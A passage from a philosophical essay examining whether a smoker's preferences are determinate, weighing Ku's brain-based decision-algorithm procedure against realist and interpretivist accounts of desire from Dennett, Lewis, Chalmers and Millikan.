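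A defender of Ku could reply that brain data will often eliminate one of the rival algorithms under the matching requirement, before any weighing starts. Suppose that on the contented algorithm, the smoker's preference for smoking doesn't depend on the craving. If the causal model implies that she would stop buying cigarettes as soon as someone removed the craving, this algorithm fails to match her brain and is eliminated regardless of the weighting. The weighting is also irrelevant to most of what people want. An algorithm on which the smoker wanted to drink poison would presumably do worse on both criteria, so it would lose whatever the weights were.

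Someone could also just pick the weights, and the procedure would then give a single answer for nearly every person. A follower of Lewis might say that the meaning of "want" already sets them. That may be right within limits, but ordinary usage seems unlikely to distinguish a weight of 39% from one of 41%. If the smoker's case depends on such a small difference, there may be no fact about which she prefers, even though the same procedure gives most people definite preferences.

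Step 6 also uses weights. Ku looks for the preferences a person would reach by deciding better according to her own standards for what to value, rather than taking her present preferences as final. Ku once hoped to extract these standards directly from the brain, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. The procedure therefore simulates many possible futures and gives more weight to those that are likely, that satisfy her standards, and in which she remains recognisably herself. After ten years of reflection, the smoker might have firmer views about cigarettes but also be a rather different person. The more weight we give to her staying the same, the closer the result will be to what she wants now.

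A commenter on Ku's outline asked how to separate real values from distortions, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in what a person values that doesn't come from satisfying that person's own standards. This rule is clear, but to apply it we need to know the person's standards, which are part of the algorithm that the earlier weighting selected.

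Another commenter noticed that the method for combining preferences only ranked outcomes from best to worst, so it couldn't be used to choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best and the worst. Ku agreed and proposed ranking gambles as well as outcomes. A ranking of gambles would separate the mild and severe readings of the smoker, removing one source of ties without any new facts about brains.

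Nobody could run the procedure on an actual person. Ku says that finding the length of the shortest program, one part of the procedure, is uncomputable and would need an approximation, and that the rest would take absurdly long. Ku intends the theory to define what a practical system should try to estimate, probably from ordinary evidence about people.

### Real states and the best description of them

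Ku does not think any of this makes desires less real. In Ku's view, physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role, "in which case the intentional states are real". Ku contrasts this position with eliminativism and describes it as combining Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation with Dennett's intentional stance.

This is realism in one sense, since the smoker's brain has its structure whether or not anyone interprets her. But on the broader definition that covers Dennett and Lewis, Ku is also an interpretivist. The best decision algorithm for the smoker's brain ranks quitting first, and that makes it true that she would rather quit. By Ku's criteria, the best algorithm cannot be wrong about her. If two weightings select different algorithms, insisting that the states in her brain are real doesn't help, because both algorithms describe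 the same real states and differ over which of them plays the role of a preference.

### When realists have no answer either

A realist who rejects all of this and looks for the preference itself, hoping to avoid ties, may still find something vague in the smoker's head. Suppose it is a stored comparison in favour of quitting, which guides her at home and at work but hardly ever in a pub. There is no exact number of situations in which it has to guide her before it counts as her preference. Chalmers discusses language models whose answers depend on the wording of the question, and suggests that we might treat them like cases of what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. A person in this condition has no definite belief, though she may have beliefs relative to a context. A realist could say that the smoker is in between preferring to quit and not preferring it.

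She might instead have two conflicting comparisons, one governing her plans and the other her purchases. Chalmers thinks that there are several notions close to our word "belief", and that arguments about which of them is really belief are partly about words. The same may well be true of "want". The complete record would then show that she prefers quitting in one sense and smoking in another. If the friend asked which she really prefers, the question would partly be about what "really" means. Or there may be no comparison at all, only habits and an answer she makes up when asked.

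In other cases, a realist may hold that there is a definite answer but that the smoker's brain alone doesn't settle it. If Millikan is right about what gives inner states their functions, the friend would also need to know about the smoker's past. If the theories that Chalmers calls the most popular are right, the friend would need to know about the smoker's surroundings too.

A realist could go further and deny that the physical facts fix what anyone wants. On this view, two smokers could be alike in every particle, with the same history and surroundings, and yet one would rather quit while the other would rather smoke. The friend couldn't find out which was which by any physical investigation. Byrne points out that interpretivism seems to exclude this possibility, because an interpreter surely wouldn't interpret two people differently unless they or their surroundings differed physically.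 So interpretivism offers some assurance, which realism by itself does not, that complete physical knowledge would leave nothing hidden about what a person wants.

Both realism and interpretivism are therefore compatible with either answer to the question of whether there is always a fact about how someone ranks two options:

| | Determinate | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Realist | The strong realist whom Dennett describes, for whom even people who deceive themselves have some particular set of beliefs and desires | Millikan, who thinks that some inner states that influence behaviour have no definite content |
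| Interpretivist | A possible position: Ku's criteria with fixed weights and a rule for breaking exact ties, so that they always select one algorithm | Dennett and Davidson, who accept that some attributions are indeterminate, and Lewis, where several imperfect interpretations tie for best |
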